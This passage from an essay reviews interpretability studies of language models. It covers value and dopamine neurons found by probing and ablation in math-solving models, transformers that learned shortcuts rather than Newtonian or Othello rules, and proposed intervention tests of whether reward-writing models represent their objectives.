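The researchers trained a probe to predict this value, then discarded the neurons to which the probe gave the least weight. With less than 1% of the neurons left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before. They called the remaining neurons value neurons.

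Predictions made before the model began its answer were only moderately accurate. Accuracy here is the probability that a problem the model solves gets a higher predicted value than one it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two tests, value neurons averaged 0.67, while the model's stated confidence averaged 0.52. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both tests. Much of the early signal might therefore reflect simple clues about difficulty. The researchers also used the number of neurons that worked best on each test, which somewhat favours their method. For predictions made at the end of an answer, accuracy was mostly above 0.8.

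The researchers ablated 1% of the neurons in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model by setting them to zero, then tested the model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random selection | 74.6% |
| Selected by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Selected by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 65.8% |
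| Value neurons | 20.3% |

Removing the value neurons in one layer reduced accuracy to 1.2%. Removing them in another layer cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% but had little effect on two tests of factual recall, raising one score by 3.6 points and lowering the other by 3.0.

These neurons are clearly important to the model, but the experiment does not show that this is because they carry value. Damage has many chances to cause an error in a long calculation, but fewer when the model recalls a fact in a few words. A more specific test would raise or lower the activity of value neurons and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to continue with its current approach while its arithmetic stays intact. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering as a next step and call their evidence preliminary. They name two possible confounds: a probe trained on other answers might select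 different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity. They also credit Nell Watson with an independent replication that improved their understanding of these results, but do not report its findings.

To calculate TD errors, the researchers estimated the model's chance of success after each paragraph by having it finish the solution many times. If a paragraph raises the chance from 40% to 80%, the error is about 0.4. They found a similarly small set of neurons that predicted these errors and called these neurons dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

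The average relationship was weaker than these examples suggest. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation averaged 0.28 across layers when the researchers counted only errors larger than 0.3, and 0.15 when they included errors down to 0.1. The signal still helped the probe choose among four possible next paragraphs. With the probe, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative method.

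The value neurons also transferred to some extent. The sets found in a base model and in two versions trained with reinforcement learning shared about 44% of their members, while random sets of that size would share about 1%. The signal therefore seems to exist before reinforcement learning, as Demircan and colleagues' results would also suggest. A probe trained on MATH500 had an accuracy of 0.69 on GSM8K, compared with 0.66 for predictions based on question length. However, if the same neurons are highly active across tasks and related models, that could explain some of the overlap.

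### Good predictions from the wrong rules

The opposite inference, from good performance to an internal model of the rules, also has problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. An observer might conclude that it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which generated the data.

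The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. It did poorly, though a model that already organised its predictions around forces should have found this easy. The law implied by its predictions bore no resemblance to Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model appeared to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits.

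To test for this more generally, Vafa and colleagues adapt a model to many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the underlying state. They then ask two questions about its predictions for new cases:

- Do two inputs with the same state get the same prediction?
- Do two inputs with different states usually get different predictions?

In the key-and-door room, an agent holding the key ends in the same state whether it turns left and then right or right and then left. A model that gave these two histories the same prediction in 60 of 100 datasets would score 0.6 on the first question. The second question is needed because a model that gave the same prediction for every history would score a perfect 1 on the first.

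Models trained on the board game Othello did poorly on this test. They seemed to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. That is enough to predict legal moves but not to answer other questions about the position.

Vafa and colleagues also point out that if researchers can decode several descriptions of the state from the same network, ordinary probes can't show which one the network uses. For Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether the researchers described the board by colour or by whose turn it was.

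These transformers were much narrower than the language models that write rewards, and the network may have contained some trace of Newton's law even though it failed to apply the law after brief fine-tuning. The results also don't contradict the theorem that general agents must contain world models, since the orbit model had trained for only one task. But a language model could also use shortcuts when it writes rewards. It might include a bonus for picking up the key because it has information about the lock, or because code for picking up keys often comes before code for opening doors.

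### From solving problems to writing rewards

The signals in these experiments concern different things from the ones a designer model would need.

| Signal | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|
| Value features in Llama during the fruit task | This choice should lead to points for Llama |
| Value neurons during a mathematics problem | The model will probably get the answer right |
| A value signal for the sub-agent's task | The agent in the room is close to success |

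Only a signal like the last one would be direct evidence that a designer model represents the objective it is writing into code. If a designer model has value neurons, their activity while it writes might instead reflect how likely its code is to be accepted. That activity could be high even while the model writes a reward that makes the agent walk in circles.

None of these studies recorded a model's internal activity while it wrote a reward function. The reward design experiments, from Eureka to BIRD, evaluated the code and the trained policies. Most used models such as GPT-4 and Claude, whose internal activity outside researchers can't inspect. But URDP used DeepSeek-V3, whose public weights would let them do so.

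With such a model, researchers could run the intervention test that shows whether a model uses information or only carries it. Just before the model writes the reward term for holding the key, they would swap in its internal activity from reading a description in which the door opens only for an agent without the key. They would then check whether the bonus becomes a penalty.

Researchers could then ask the model to write the room's transition rules and make the same replacement. If the rule for opening the door also changed, the two pieces of code would probably depend on a shared representation of how the door works. If only the reward changed, the information might be specific to how the model writes rewards.
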